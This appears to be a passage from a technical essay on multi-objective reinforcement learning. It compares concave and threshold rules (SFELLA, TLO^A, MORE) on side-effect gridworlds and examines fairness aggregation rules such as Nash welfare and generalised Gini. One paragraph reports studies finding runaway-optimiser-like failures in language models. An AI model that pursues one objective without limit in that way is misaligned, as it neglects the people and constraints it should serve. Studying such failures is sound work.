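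For the three serious applications, SFELLA is less sensitive to units than a plain sum. If Abdullah multiplies the original all-species scores by a factor *k*, a plain sum selects disease eradication only when *k* is between 0.2 and 1.8. SFELLA selects it for any *k* above 0.025, because the logarithm turns a large change of scale into a modest, nearly equal addition to each positive score.

SFELLA depends on the units far more below zero. The hundredfold change raises its value for the rat research from −5 × 10²¹ to −0.65. In the larger units, Abdullah would fund the research if its humans-only score were 23. In the original units, that score would have to be roughly exp(5 × 10²¹), a number with more than a billion trillion digits. Whether harm to animals effectively rules out a project therefore depends on the choice of units, which the theory leaves open.

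Smith and his co-authors are aware of this. They designed SFELLA for standardised scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3, and acknowledge that the scores in their tests varied much more widely. SFELLA has one clear advantage over normalisation in that it scores each option independently of the others. Adding a hopeless application therefore can't change the order of the rest, unless Abdullah uses the list of applications to set the scale.

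### Thresholds and strict priority

The rule that Smith and his co-authors wanted to beat uses a threshold instead of a curve. It comes from *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, who wanted agents to avoid unacceptable side effects. Its name, TLO^A, stands for thresholded lexicographic ordering, with the A marking alignment as the objective that has the threshold. If *A* is an action's alignment score and *τ* is the threshold, the agent keeps the actions with the highest value of

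min(*τ*, *A*)

and chooses the one with the best performance score among them. All actions that reach the threshold tie at *τ*, so any further alignment is worth nothing. Below the threshold, no amount of performance can make up for lost alignment. The exchange rate is therefore infinite on one side of the threshold and zero on the other.

*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same idea for any number of objectives, which are ranked in a fixed order and each have their own threshold. If the humans-only theory comes first, raising Abdullah's threshold from 9 to 9.5 changes his choice from disease eradication to cash transfers, the only application that reaches 9.5.

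Smith and his co-authors prefer a curve to a threshold for two main reasons. A designer may not know where to put the threshold, and few people care intensely about an objective up to some point and then not at all. But a threshold has an advantage for someone without an exchange rate. Abdullah can state it on one theory's own scale, for example as the humans-only score of a particular project, without comparing that theory's units with any other's.

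It is harder to guarantee that an agent will learn to follow such rules. Most learning methods of this kind rely on the Bellman equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. With a threshold, the best next action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, which the equation leaves out. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that earlier methods for ordered objectives were heuristics without theoretical guarantees and that some could fail to reach the goal. It proposes fixes and a new algorithm. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents a family of algorithms for strict priority without thresholds and proves that they converge to the right behaviour.

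### Four gridworlds

Smith and his co-authors published their tests in 2022. The agents were simple programs that learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive a numerical reward after each step and gradually estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run. These estimates are called Q-values, and an agent with two objectives keeps a separate one for each objective. To compare actions, it applies the concave function to each action's two Q-values and adds the results.

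The agents learned four tasks based on Vamplew's. In BreakableBottles, an agent has to deliver two bottles along a corridor of five squares. If it carries both at once, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on the way and breaking it. It can avoid the risk by carrying one bottle at a time, but this takes longer. UnbreakableBottles is the same except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can quickly push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take longer and push it sideways, which it can undo. In Doors, the agent can reach the goal in 6 moves if it leaves doors open behind it, in 8 if it closes them, or in 10 by a corridor that avoids them.

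The performance reward subtracts one point per step and adds 50 for completing the task. The alignment reward subtracts points for side effects, such as a bottle on the floor, a moved box or an open door. Smith and his co-authors then graded the agents on a third measure that the agents never saw. It equals the performance reward minus a larger penalty for damage that remains at the end: 50 for each bottle on the floor, 25 for each wall touching the box, and 10 for an open door.

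Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, or complete attempts at the task, and then ran another 100 without learning. Smith and his co-authors repeated every experiment 100 times. The scores during learning are low partly because the agents act almost at random at first.

| Task | SFELLA, learning | TLO^A, learning | Plain sum, learning | SFELLA, after | TLO^A, after | Plain sum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
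| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.70 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 |

SFELLA did better than TLO^A during learning on three of the four tasks, but the difference was large only in BreakableBottles. There, a TLO^A agent that picks up both bottles while exploring sometimes stalls because of the decision paralysis described in the previous section. In some repetitions, its performance stopped improving around episode 2,000 and did not catch up with SFELLA's until around episode 4,000. An agent using SFELLA always gives some weight to finishing the task, so it keeps moving. Faster learning matters most for a machine that has to learn in the real world, where each mistake does damage.

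In Sokoban, SFELLA did worse than TLO^A even after training, averaging 4.36 against 40. The abstract's claim that SFELLA learned faster on three of four tasks and then reached the same optimal performance is therefore true only of those three. An agent that pushes the box into the corner scores −4 and one that takes the safe route scores 40, so 4.36 is exactly what the average of 100 runs would be if 19 ended with the safe route and 81 with the box in the corner. Smith and his co-authors suggest that agents may do better in Sokoban by getting alignment right before pursuing performance, as TLO^A does.

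ELA did better than SFELLA in Sokoban, scoring 5.28 during learning, but much worse in Doors (−9.33) and UnbreakableBottles (16.35). One possible reason is that ELA's curve is almost flat at high scores. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 1 − exp(−*x*) rounds to exactly 1 when *x* is above about 38, so the agent may treat performance scores of 43 and 45 as equal. Smith and his co-authors don't test this explanation.

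SEBA did no better than the plain sum, scoring nearly the same on all four tasks. It requires alignment scores of zero or less, but the tasks scored *changes* in alignment, so repairing damage earned a positive score. SEBA squares each alignment score and makes the result negative, which turns a score of 1 into −1, so it penalised an agent as much for closing a door as for opening one. Even with suitable scores, SEBA protects less well than a plain sum against small violations, because it shrinks an alignment score of −0.1 to −0.01.

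### What happened when the units changed

To test how much the units matter, Smith and his co-authors repeated each experiment with the performance scores multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, and then did the same with the alignment scores. They expected SFELLA to handle these changes better than TLO^A. The table gives the results for Sokoban after learning.

| Performance scores multiplied by | SFELLA | TLO^A | Plain sum |
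|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| 0.1 | 32.52 | 40.00 | −4.00 |
| 1 | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 |
| 10 | 3.04 | 40.00 | −4.00 |
| 100 | 3.04 | 40.00 | −4.00 |

SFELLA's failure in Sokoban therefore came from the units. Multiplying the alignment scores by 10 also fixes it, giving 10.92 during learning and 40 afterwards. TLO^A learned the safe route at every scale, and its results after learning hardly changed on the other three tasks either. This is expected because TLO^A uses performance scores only to rank the actions that alignment leaves open, and multiplying all of those scores by 100 doesn't change the ranking.

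But TLO^A depends on the units of the objective with the threshold, unless the designer adjusts the threshold to match. When the alignment scores were cut to a tenth, TLO^A left the doors open and scored 25, while SFELLA still closed them and scored 43. When those scores were cut to a hundredth, none of the rules learned the safe behaviour in Doors or Sokoban.

In the 16 combinations where the alignment scores changed, the published results during learning show SFELLA significantly ahead of TLO^A in six and behind in two (the paper's text gives five and two). When the performance scores changed, SFELLA was ahead in ten and behind in five. Smith and his co-authors call the support for their prediction mixed, but in their discussion they say the finding was contrary to it.

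SFELLA was more consistently robust to inflated performance scores than the plain sum. When those scores were a hundred times as large, agents using SFELLA still learned to protect the bottles and close the doors, scoring 36 and 43, while agents using a plain sum scored 16.25 and 25. The logarithm explains this, because multiplying a large score by 100 adds only about 4.6 to its transformed value.

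However, the plain sum did very well once it had a suitable exchange rate. With the alignment scores multiplied by 100, it scored best during learning on every task, with 6.05 in BreakableBottles, 3.95 in Doors, 27.42 in UnbreakableBottles and 10.86 in Sokoban. All four are higher than TLO^A's scores with the original units, and only slightly below SFELLA's on the three tasks where SFELLA did well.

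This is less surprising given how the tests are graded. In an earlier version of the paper, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) report that the hidden measure counts one unit of alignment as worth 10 to 50 units of performance, depending on the task, a weighting they describe as arbitrary. So each task has a correct exchange rate that the agents aren't given. The tests can show whether a rule works when the rate is unknown, but not whether it chooses well when no rate exists, because grading that case would require assuming one.

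### Curves with steps in them

Smith and his co-authors thought SFELLA learned quickly because it responds to every change in a score, while a threshold ignores most of them. They tested this by rounding one objective's Q-values to the nearest multiple of some step size before applying the curve. If they were right, larger steps should make SFELLA learn more like TLO^A.

In BreakableBottles, rounding the alignment scores to the nearest 0.01 left SFELLA's average at 6.61. Rounding to the nearest 1 reduced it to 4.08, and rounding to the nearest 100 reduced it to 1.39, below the 1.82 that TLO^A scored in this experiment. Rounding the performance scores to the nearest 1 had little effect (6.37), but rounding them to the nearest 100 reduced the average to −40.38.

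The first set of results supports the hypothesis. The collapse at the end of the second set adds little evidence, since completing the task is worth only 50 points and steps of 100 hide nearly everything the agent could learn about performance. An agent that can't detect the reward for delivering bottles will do badly with any curve. Coarse steps occasionally helped. In UnbreakableBottles, rounding alignment to the nearest 1 raised the average from 27.94 to 28.77, perhaps because the agent gave less weight to bottles it could pick up again.

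The comparison with TLO^A isn't quite fair to either method. TLO^A's threshold was already well placed for these tasks, while rounding determined where the steps in SFELLA's curve fell. Smith and his co-authors expect moving the steps to improve SFELLA's results. They also point out that a designer using TLO^A with many objectives would have to find a good threshold for each, which SFELLA avoids. But SFELLA needs a good scale for each objective, as the Sokoban results show.

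### Food, drink and gold

Another experiment used a task from Rolf that never ends. An agent moves among a food square, a drink square and the gap between them. Each step on the food square adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink, and each step on the drink square adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. Each step in the gap removes a little of both. The best move can depend on what the agent already has, so Smith and his co-authors gave it a running total of its recent rewards on each objective.

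An agent using a plain sum settled on one resource and neglected the other. Agents using MORE or SFELLA alternated between the two, spending about 57 per cent of their time on drink and 11 per cent on food. The SFELLA agents ended up with slightly more food, equivalent to about four extra steps on the food square out of 5,000.

The two rules differ more when large gains are available. Smith and his co-authors added a gold square where the agent loses food and drink but collects gold, which it never loses. When each step there gave 0.1 gold, the agents using either rule almost ignored the square. When each step gave 1.6, the agent using SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps there, compared with 40 for the agent using MORE.

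This follows from the formulas. Under MORE, increasing a score from 1 to infinity adds only exp(−1), or about 0.37, whereas under SFELLA, doubling a large score always adds about 0.69. A MORE agent with a high score therefore has hardly any reason to raise it further. Once the gold value passed a threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4 per step, the MORE agent visited the gold square less often as each visit became more rewarding.

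Smith and his co-authors present SFELLA's behaviour as a success, because it collected close to 100 units of gold per 1,000 steps and ended up only about 2 units short of food and drink. That is a good trade-off if gold, food and drink are all ordinary goods. If food and drink are needs, the steady deficit in both is worrying, because an animal that ran one would eventually starve however much gold it had. The choice between the two curves therefore depends on whether the objectives are needs or ordinary goods, and a designer who wants to protect needs might prefer MORE's indifference to wealth.

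An agent using MORE also wastes steps, because it tries to keep the resources balanced at every moment and so crosses the gap more often. An agent using SFELLA tolerates temporary imbalances. On the version of the task with ordinary gold, it collected more food than the MORE agent, with no significant loss of drink.

### Each step or the whole outcome

In all of these experiments, the agents applied the curve to long-run values. A designer could instead apply it to the reward at each step and let the agent add up the results, but this changes what the agent is cautious about. The table shows SFELLA applied both ways to rewards on a single objective.

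| Rewards over three steps | Curve applied to the expected total | Curve applied to each step |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | −19.1 | −5.2 |
| −3, 0, 0 | −19.1 | −19.1 |
| −3, 3, 0 | 0 | −17.7 |
| 10% chance of −10, otherwise all 0 | −1.7 | −2,202 |

Applying a concave function to the total treats three small losses like one large loss, and lets a later gain cancel an earlier loss. Applying it to each step penalises a sudden large loss more heavily, and an equal gain later doesn't fully cancel it. The right choice depends on the objective. Missing a meal and eating double later does little harm, but nobody can make up for a fatal accident by being extra safe the next day.

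The last row concerns risk. A Q-value is an average over everything that might happen, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 has the same Q-value as a certain loss of 1. An agent that applies SFELLA to Q-values is therefore cautious about imbalance between objectives but not about risk, although the paper's title describes the method as risk-averse. The Nash rule has the same limitation. Transforming each step's reward instead makes the agent cautious about the risk of losses that arrive all at once, because the curve magnifies those losses before they are averaged.

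In the earlier version of their paper, Smith and colleagues repeated the four gridworld tasks, applying the curve to each step's reward. SFELLA lost its advantage over TLO^A in BreakableBottles and did much worse in Doors, but still improved on TLO^A in some versions of UnbreakableBottles. They suggest that the two ways of applying the curve eventually lead to the same values and differ only in how fast the agent learns. That can be true for a single step with a fixed reward but, as the table shows, it isn't true in general, so part of the difference in their results may come from agents pursuing different goals.

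Transforming each step's reward also turns several objectives into one ordinary reward, which any standard learning method can handle. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate derive the conditions under which a single reward that depends only on the current step can represent a task with several objectives, and find that for most such tasks it can't. The same holds for most tasks that involve an attitude to risk. A designer who wants balance over a whole life, or caution about the total outcome, will usually have to give the agent more than one reward.

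### Later work

Rolf later applied his approach to curiosity. An agent that explores for its own sake learns more, but it may neglect something urgent. *Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) uses a framework called C-MORE to make curiosity one objective among several, so that needs such as self-sustenance can take priority. The paper compares C-MORE with the standard linear approach.

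Pihlakas, one of SFELLA's three designers, went on to build better tests. In the four gridworlds, a higher score on the performance objective is always better, but many real objectives don't work that way. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024, revised November 2025), Pihlakas and Pyykkö present tasks modelled on biology and economics, in which agents have to keep quantities near a target, deal with diminishing returns and share resources with other agents.

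When the designer scores deviations from a target as losses, SFELLA gives −6.4 for two degrees too hot and −53.6 for four. But the designer has to know which objectives have targets. If the agent treats food as something to accumulate, the logarithm never stops rising, so collecting more always adds to the score.

The same concern now extends to language models. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gives them simplified versions of biological and economic tasks. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a summary by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, describes the aim as checking whether runaway optimisation, a familiar worry about reinforcement learners, is still relevant. It reports systematic failures that resemble runaway optimisation. Smith and his co-authors could insert a concave curve between an agent's estimates and its choice because the agent kept a separate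 number for each objective. A language model that answers in text has no such numbers to transform, so a developer would have to build the curve into its training and then check that the model had learned to behave accordingly.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that any reward combining rival moral theories depends on how someone scaled each one. Their design returns to strict priority for the most serious matters. A filter first removes actions that violate non-negotiable constraints. Depending on the context, the agent then selects either a policy that expresses stable virtues or one that aims at the best outcomes. The framework is conceptual, and they report no tests of it. They also leave open whether an agent could learn when to switch policies without reducing all its ethical guidance to a single reward again.

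## How does balancing across people's preferences implement fairness?

Smith and colleagues say that an agent can use their concave functions to balance different people's preferences, and that this implements fairness between them. Suppose Ann and Bob have three plans for a shared budget, each scored by how well it satisfies each person's preferences. Plan A scores 12 for Ann and 1 for Bob, plan B scores 8 and 4, and plan C scores 5 for each. A plain sum picks A, with 13 points against 12 for B and 10 for C, although Bob gets almost nothing from it. SFELLA, the rule from the previous section that uses a logarithm for positive scores, picks B.

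B looks fairer than A. But C is more equal than B, and nobody has yet said whether a point means the same for Ann as for Bob.

### The transfer principle

Economists often judge whether a rule favours equality by the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, under which taking something from a better-off person and giving the same amount to a worse-off person is an improvement, as long as the recipient doesn't end up better off than the giver was. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne give an example with three people, in which 7, 5 and 2 units are better than 9, 5 and 0. A plain sum ranks the two equally, because both total 14.

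A sum of concave functions satisfies the principle if the same function is applied to everyone's score and its curve keeps flattening as it rises. Because the curve is steeper at lower scores, a transfer smaller than the gap between two people then adds more to the worse-off person's term in the sum than it takes from the better-off person's, so the total rises. For example, moving 3 points from someone with 8 to someone with 0 raises the sum of square roots from 2.83 to 3.97.

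In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) include two other conditions in their definition of fairness, efficiency and impartiality. Efficiency means that raising one person's score without lowering anyone else's is an improvement. Impartiality means that swapping two people's scores makes no difference. SFELLA satisfies all three conditions, so Smith and his co-authors' claim is correct by this definition. TLO^A, the threshold rule they tested it against, isn't impartial, because it puts one objective before the other.

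But the transfer principle covers only transfers in which nothing is lost. Moving from plan A to plan B takes 4 points from Ann and gives Bob 3, and moving from B to C takes another 3 from her and gives him only 1. Rules that satisfy the principle can differ on whether such losses are acceptable.

### Rules between the sum and the minimum

Maximizing the utilitarian sum rules out accepting a lower total for the sake of equality. Maximin raises the lowest score no matter how much the total falls. Leximin works like maximin, but when two options have the same lowest score, it compares their second-lowest scores, and so on.

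Nash welfare multiplies the scores, as the Nash bargaining rule does with gains over a fallback. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, place it in a family of averages. To calculate one, you raise each score to a power *p*, average the results, and take the *p*th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes Nash welfare, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the lowest score. Plan A wins when *p* is above about 0.8, plan B when *p* is between about −2.2 and 0.8, and plan C when *p* is lower.

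The generalised Gini rule sorts the scores from lowest to highest, gives the lowest the largest weight and the highest the smallest, and adds up the weighted scores. If the two weights sum to one, A wins when the weight on the lower score is below 0.57, B wins between 0.57 and 0.75, and C wins above 0.75.

Lorenz dominance doesn't require choosing weights. For each option, you list the lowest score, then the sum of the two lowest, then the three lowest, and so on up to the total. One option dominates another if its list is at least as high in every place and higher in at least one. The lists for plans A, B and C are (1, 13), (4, 12) and (5, 10), so none of them dominates another.

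Lorenz dominance tells us where all generalised Gini rules agree. With two people, and a weight *w*₁ on the lower score that is larger than the weight *w*₂ on the higher one,

*w*₁ × lower + *w*₂ × higher = (*w*₁ − *w*₂) × lower + *w*₂ × total

Both multipliers on the right are positive. An option with a higher lower score and a higher total therefore wins whatever the weights are.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

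If we now multiply all of Bob's scores by four, the plans score (12, 4), (8, 16) and (5, 20). Bob still ranks the plans in the same order, with the same ratios between the gaps in his scores, and only the size of his units compared with Ann's has changed.

| Rule | Original choice | With Bob's scores × 4 | What it compares between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | A | C | units |
| Maximin and leximin | C | B | levels |
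| Generalised Gini, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | C | B | units and levels |
| Lorenz dominance | no verdict | rejects A | units and levels |
| Nash welfare | B | B | neither, but each person needs a zero point |

To use the sum, you have to know whether a step up Bob's scale is worth more than a step up Ann's, but not which of them is better off. To use maximin, you have to know who is better off, but not whose step is worth more. If one of Bob's points is worth *k* of Ann's, the sum picks A when *k* is below 1.33, B when it is between 1.33 and 3, and C, Bob's favourite, when it is higher. Maximin picks C when *k* is below 1.25, B when it is between 1.25 and 8, and A when it is higher. A high *k* is a reason to give Bob more under the sum, because he gains a lot from each improvement, but a reason to give him less under maximin, because he is already well off.

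Nash welfare picks B either way because, like the Nash bargaining rule, it doesn't depend on anyone's units. Fan and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, since designers don't have to adjust the scales. But adding 10 to each of Bob's scores makes A win with 132, against 112 for B and 75 for C. Someone therefore has to decide what level of satisfaction counts as zero for Bob. With people there is often an obvious choice, such as what each would have if they couldn't agree.

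People are also easier to compare than theories. Ann and Bob have similar bodies and needs. If she has a migraine and he has to listen to music he dislikes, we can usually tell who is worse off. Such comparisons are rough, but they may be good enough, because plan B has both the highest total and the highest minimum whenever *k* is between 1.33 and 3. It then Lorenz-dominates the other two plans, and every rule in the table picks it.

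### How much priority should the worst off have?

Rawls, who defended maximin as a principle of justice, objected that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one person. A person can reasonably accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, because she will enjoy the gain. But if Bob loses so that Ann can gain more, he gets nothing in return. This is a reason to care about how scores are distributed as well as their total. However, Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and he measured people's positions by goods such as income and wealth, not by how satisfied they were. His argument therefore only indirectly supports applying maximin to preference scores in everyday decisions.

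Leximin puts even a tiny benefit to the worst-off person ahead of huge benefits to everyone else. Fleurbaey and his co-authors find this implausible, and they also reject utilitarianism as implausible because it gives the worst off no priority. The usual compromise is a concave sum, but they object that it lets trivial benefits to enough well-off people outweigh a significant benefit to the worst-off person. Under Nash welfare, for example, raising one person from 1 to 2 matters less than saving 69 people at 100 from losing one point each. How serious this problem is depends on the curve. Under Rolf's exponential rule, MORE, it would take more than 10⁴² people to outweigh the same benefit, so in practice the worst-off person always comes first.

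They prove that this is hard to avoid. Two conditions seem reasonable. Priority requires that a gain to a very badly off person outweighs a small enough loss to each of the best off, however many there are. Aggregation requires that, in a large enough population, large enough gains to everyone else outweigh a small enough loss to one person.

Suppose 100 people have nothing and 400 have 200 units each. Suppose also that giving 3 units to one of the poor and taking 1 from each of the rich counts as an improvement under priority. After we do this once for each poor person, the 100 have 3 units each and the 400 have 100 each. If every step was an improvement, the starting point can't have been better than this outcome.

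But consider just five people. Suppose that, by the aggregation condition, it is better for one to have nothing and four to have 200 than for one to have 3 and four to have 100, since one person loses 3 units so that four can gain 100 each. The two populations of 500 are a hundred copies of these groups. If copying everyone doesn't change which distribution is better, then the starting point, where 100 people have nothing and 400 have 200, was better after all.

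One solution is to let the ranking depend on the size of the population. In the geometric Gini rule, each person's weight is double that of the next better-off person, so the worst-off person counts for more than everyone else combined. This rule satisfies both conditions, and it ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5) by 16 to 15. But with two copies of each person, it ranks the equal distribution higher, by 75 to 66. A designer with a fixed group of users might not mind this. In a service that keeps growing, though, the same trade-off between typical users could count as fair one year and unfair the next.

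Another way out is to compare people's complaints. In a model that Fleurbaey and his co-authors take from Thomas Nagel and Thomas Scanlon, you compare two options at a time and choose the one under which the biggest complaint anyone has is smaller. This satisfies both conditions too, but its rankings can form a cycle. If a person's complaint is the square root of what they could have had under the other option minus the square root of what they get, then (1, 1, 15) is better than (1, 0, 17), which is better than (0, 0, 25), which is better than (1, 1, 15). Fleurbaey and his co-authors don't endorse either solution.

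### Chances or results

Suppose Ann and Bob can't share a concert ticket. The ticket is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and it would be equally good for either of them to have it. The independence axiom, which Harsanyi's theorem relies on, implies that tossing a coin for the ticket is no better than giving it to Ann. Peter Diamond objected that the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

A rule can match Diamond's judgment if it is applied to expected scores. The toss gives each person an expected score of 0.5, so its Nash welfare, the square root of the product of their expected scores, is 0.5. Giving Ann the ticket without a toss has a Nash welfare of 0.

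Fan and colleagues reject this approach because, like the Nash bargaining rule, it favours the toss over a guaranteed split that gives each user slightly less than 0.5. They don't want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode and balanced only on average. They therefore calculate the Nash welfare of each possible result and then take the average, which favours the guaranteed split. But their rule gives a score of 0 both to the toss and to handing Ann the ticket, so it can't be used to explain why tossing a coin would be fairer.

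A compromise is to average the two measures. If the certain split gives each person 0.49, it scores 0.49, the toss scores 0.25, and giving Ann the ticket scores 0. Most people would probably rank the three options in that order. But if the coin lands in Ann's favour and the rule is applied again, it recommends another toss, because Bob now has no chance of getting the ticket. To avoid this, the rule has to take into account the chance he has already had.

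Judging results is also computationally harder than judging expected scores. Earlier researchers had found an efficient method for expected scores in small problems. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, even when nothing is random. The proof takes a problem already known to be hard, allocating indivisible items, and turns it into a task where the agent hands out the items one by one.

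Siddique and colleagues prove that an agent that may choose at random can do at least as well on the generalised Gini rule as one that may not. Their result relies on applying the rule to expected scores. If fairness concerns results instead, an agent that remembers the past gains nothing from randomising, because a random policy's expected welfare is an average over the fixed policies it mixes, and at least one of those must do at least as well as the average. Whether a fair agent should randomise therefore depends on whether Diamond was right that people's chances matter to fairness, as well as their results.

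### Expensive tastes and exaggerated preferences

Even if we could measure preferences perfectly, satisfying them equally might not be fair. Suppose Bob's scores are low because he enjoys only rare wines, while Ann is happy with beer. An agent following maximin would then spend more of their shared budget on Bob. Ronald Dworkin used cases like this to argue that justice requires equal resources, not equal welfare. Most people would feel Bob has no claim to Ann's share, particularly if he deliberately acquired the taste. They would feel differently if his scores were low because an illness made ordinary food painful to eat. An agent that sees only the scores can't tell these cases apart. Giving Ann and Bob equal money doesn't solve this, because it ignores the illness as well as the taste.

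People can also misreport what they want, and the lie that works depends on the rule. Under the sum, Bob can get his favourite plan, C, by multiplying his scores by four. Under maximin, the same exaggeration would lose him C, and people gain by seeming deprived instead. If Ann divides her scores by ten, the lowest scores for A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so her favourite, A, wins. Neither trick works under Nash welfare, but Ann can get A by subtracting 7 from all her scores. Plan C is then below zero for her, which rules it out, and A beats B by 5 to 4. Scaling everyone's scores to the same range would stop all these lies from working, but Ann could still pretend to like B less than she does.

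### Fairness tests with learning agents

Fan and colleagues give the example of a delivery company whose learning agent neglects places that are hard to reach. When the engineers give those places more weight, the agent neglects other places. To test this, they simulated a taxi that serves several routes, each a separate objective, and can carry only one passenger at a time. One agent maximised a weighted sum of the objectives, using the weights that a search found to give the highest Nash welfare. Another used their method, which keeps a separate estimate for each objective and chooses the action that gives the highest Nash welfare, counting past rewards.

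Over 50 runs, the weighted-sum agent had the highest average reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because it favoured the shortest trips. The paper's agent had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest average reward. An agent that served one route for 227 steps and then moved on to the next did almost as well, but finding the number 227 required a separate search.

In Fan and colleagues' other test, agents collected gold, gems and swords. The weighted-sum agent tended to neglect swords, but when the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems. The Nash agent collected much the same mixture after the change as before it.

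To be fair over time, an agent needs to remember what it has already given each user. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, one user has received 10 points and the other none. The agent can now give 10 to the second user or 5 to each. It scores the two options using generalised Gini weights of 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the other. If it looks only at future rewards, the options score 2 and 5, so it gives 5 to each. If it also counts past rewards, it compares totals of (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so it gives the second user all 10.

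Park and colleagues tested their maximin method on a simulated crossroads where more cars arrived from the north and south than from the east and west. Each road's score was the negative of its cars' total waiting time. On the worst road, their agent scored −1,455, against −2,397 for an agent that maximised the average and −1,837 for an older maximin method. The standard deviation across the four roads was 175 for their agent and 937 for the averaging agent. Their agent learned to put 73 per cent of the weight on the two busier roads.

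But equalizing total waiting time across roads can leave individual drivers with unequal waits. If two roads have the same total waiting time and one has twice as many cars, drivers on the quieter road wait twice as long on average. An agent that compared average waits would have treated those drivers better.

In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) had agents plan public transport lines in simulations of Xi'an and Amsterdam. They sorted each city's neighbourhoods by house price into two to ten groups. A group's score was the percentage of its travel demand that the new line met. This is a form of normalisation, because a single trip counts for more in a group that travels less.

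Their agent learns a set of lines that don't Lorenz-dominate each other, and a planner then chooses one. With ten groups in Xi'an, the basic Lorenz method produced fewer than ten options, while a similar method that looks for the whole Pareto frontier produced more than sixty. The Lorenz method was designed to combine a high total with equality, and it did this better than the other method whatever the number of groups. More surprisingly, with more than four groups, it also covered a larger part of the range of possible trade-offs. Michailidis and colleagues explain that the Pareto frontier becomes too large for the other method to learn. They trained every method for only 30,000 steps, so the gap might shrink with more training.

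Lorenz dominance leaves some very unequal options in the set. Michailidis and colleagues point out that it keeps both (8, 0) and (3, 4), because the total for (8, 0) is one point higher. They therefore also tried steering the agent towards balanced targets, which helped when there were many groups. A planner who wants more options can instead adjust a setting to move the criterion towards Pareto dominance.

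Siddique and colleagues (2026) trained a single network for the whole range of generalised Gini weights to try to offer many fair policies at once. One version of their agent has no memory of past rewards, another remembers them, and a third also chooses at random. They compared these versions with three established methods on three tasks, using five random seeds. The tasks were protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three kinds of resource, and advertising seven products.

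All three versions got higher generalised Gini scores than the established methods, but this is weak evidence because the established methods weren't trained to maximise that score. Coverage of possible trade-offs is a fairer test because it doesn't reward equality directly. The version with memory and random choice scored 24.4 for coverage on the resource task, against 17.5 for the best established method. Its leads on the animal task (2.91 to 2.82) and the advertising task (10.62 to 10.55) were much smaller and well within the reported variation. So the method didn't give up coverage for fairness, but it clearly improved coverage only on the resource task.

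On the resource task, two of the established methods had fairly equal scores partly because they collected little of any resource, so a measure of equality alone would have made them look good.

Siddique and colleagues also argue that at least one fair policy always maximises some weighted sum. This is true if the agent may randomise, but not otherwise. If the only options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), a generalised Gini rule with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 picks the third, which does not maximise any weighted sum. They acknowledge that their method can miss options like this.

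They describe the weights as users' preferences, and test the agents with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, then 0.9 and 0.1. But the generalised Gini rule always gives the larger weight to whichever score is lower, so the two settings are equivalent. A user can ask for more or less equality between otters and abalone, but can't ask the agent to favour otters.

### Who counts, and for how much?

None of these agents had to find out what anyone wanted. Their designers decided what to count, whether that was trips, waiting times or sales. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that moral choices like these remain even when a machine responds to moral disagreement by following people's collective preferences. They write that combining preferences can't replace moral reasoning and "merely relocates it", because someone still has to decide whose preferences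 count, how to measure them and which rule to combine them with.

They give the example of a content moderator, a program that has to decide whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph. The photograph documents the horrors of war, but it also shows a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, who is still alive. If the program's designers chose to follow the preferences of the platform's users, they would have to decide whether to include children who might see the picture, and whether Kim Phúc should have a say even if she has never used the platform. If she should, they would have to decide whether her preference counts the same as that of someone scrolling past. Voting on these questions wouldn't help, because the designers would first have to decide who could vote.

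Baum and Slavkovik add that training a model can hide such choices. When a developer trains a language model on many people's ratings, the model combines their preferences in some way, even if nobody has chosen a rule. Developers can still ask people what they want, but this is a reason to state the rule openly, so that someone in Bob's position can object to it.

### Are theories owed fairness?

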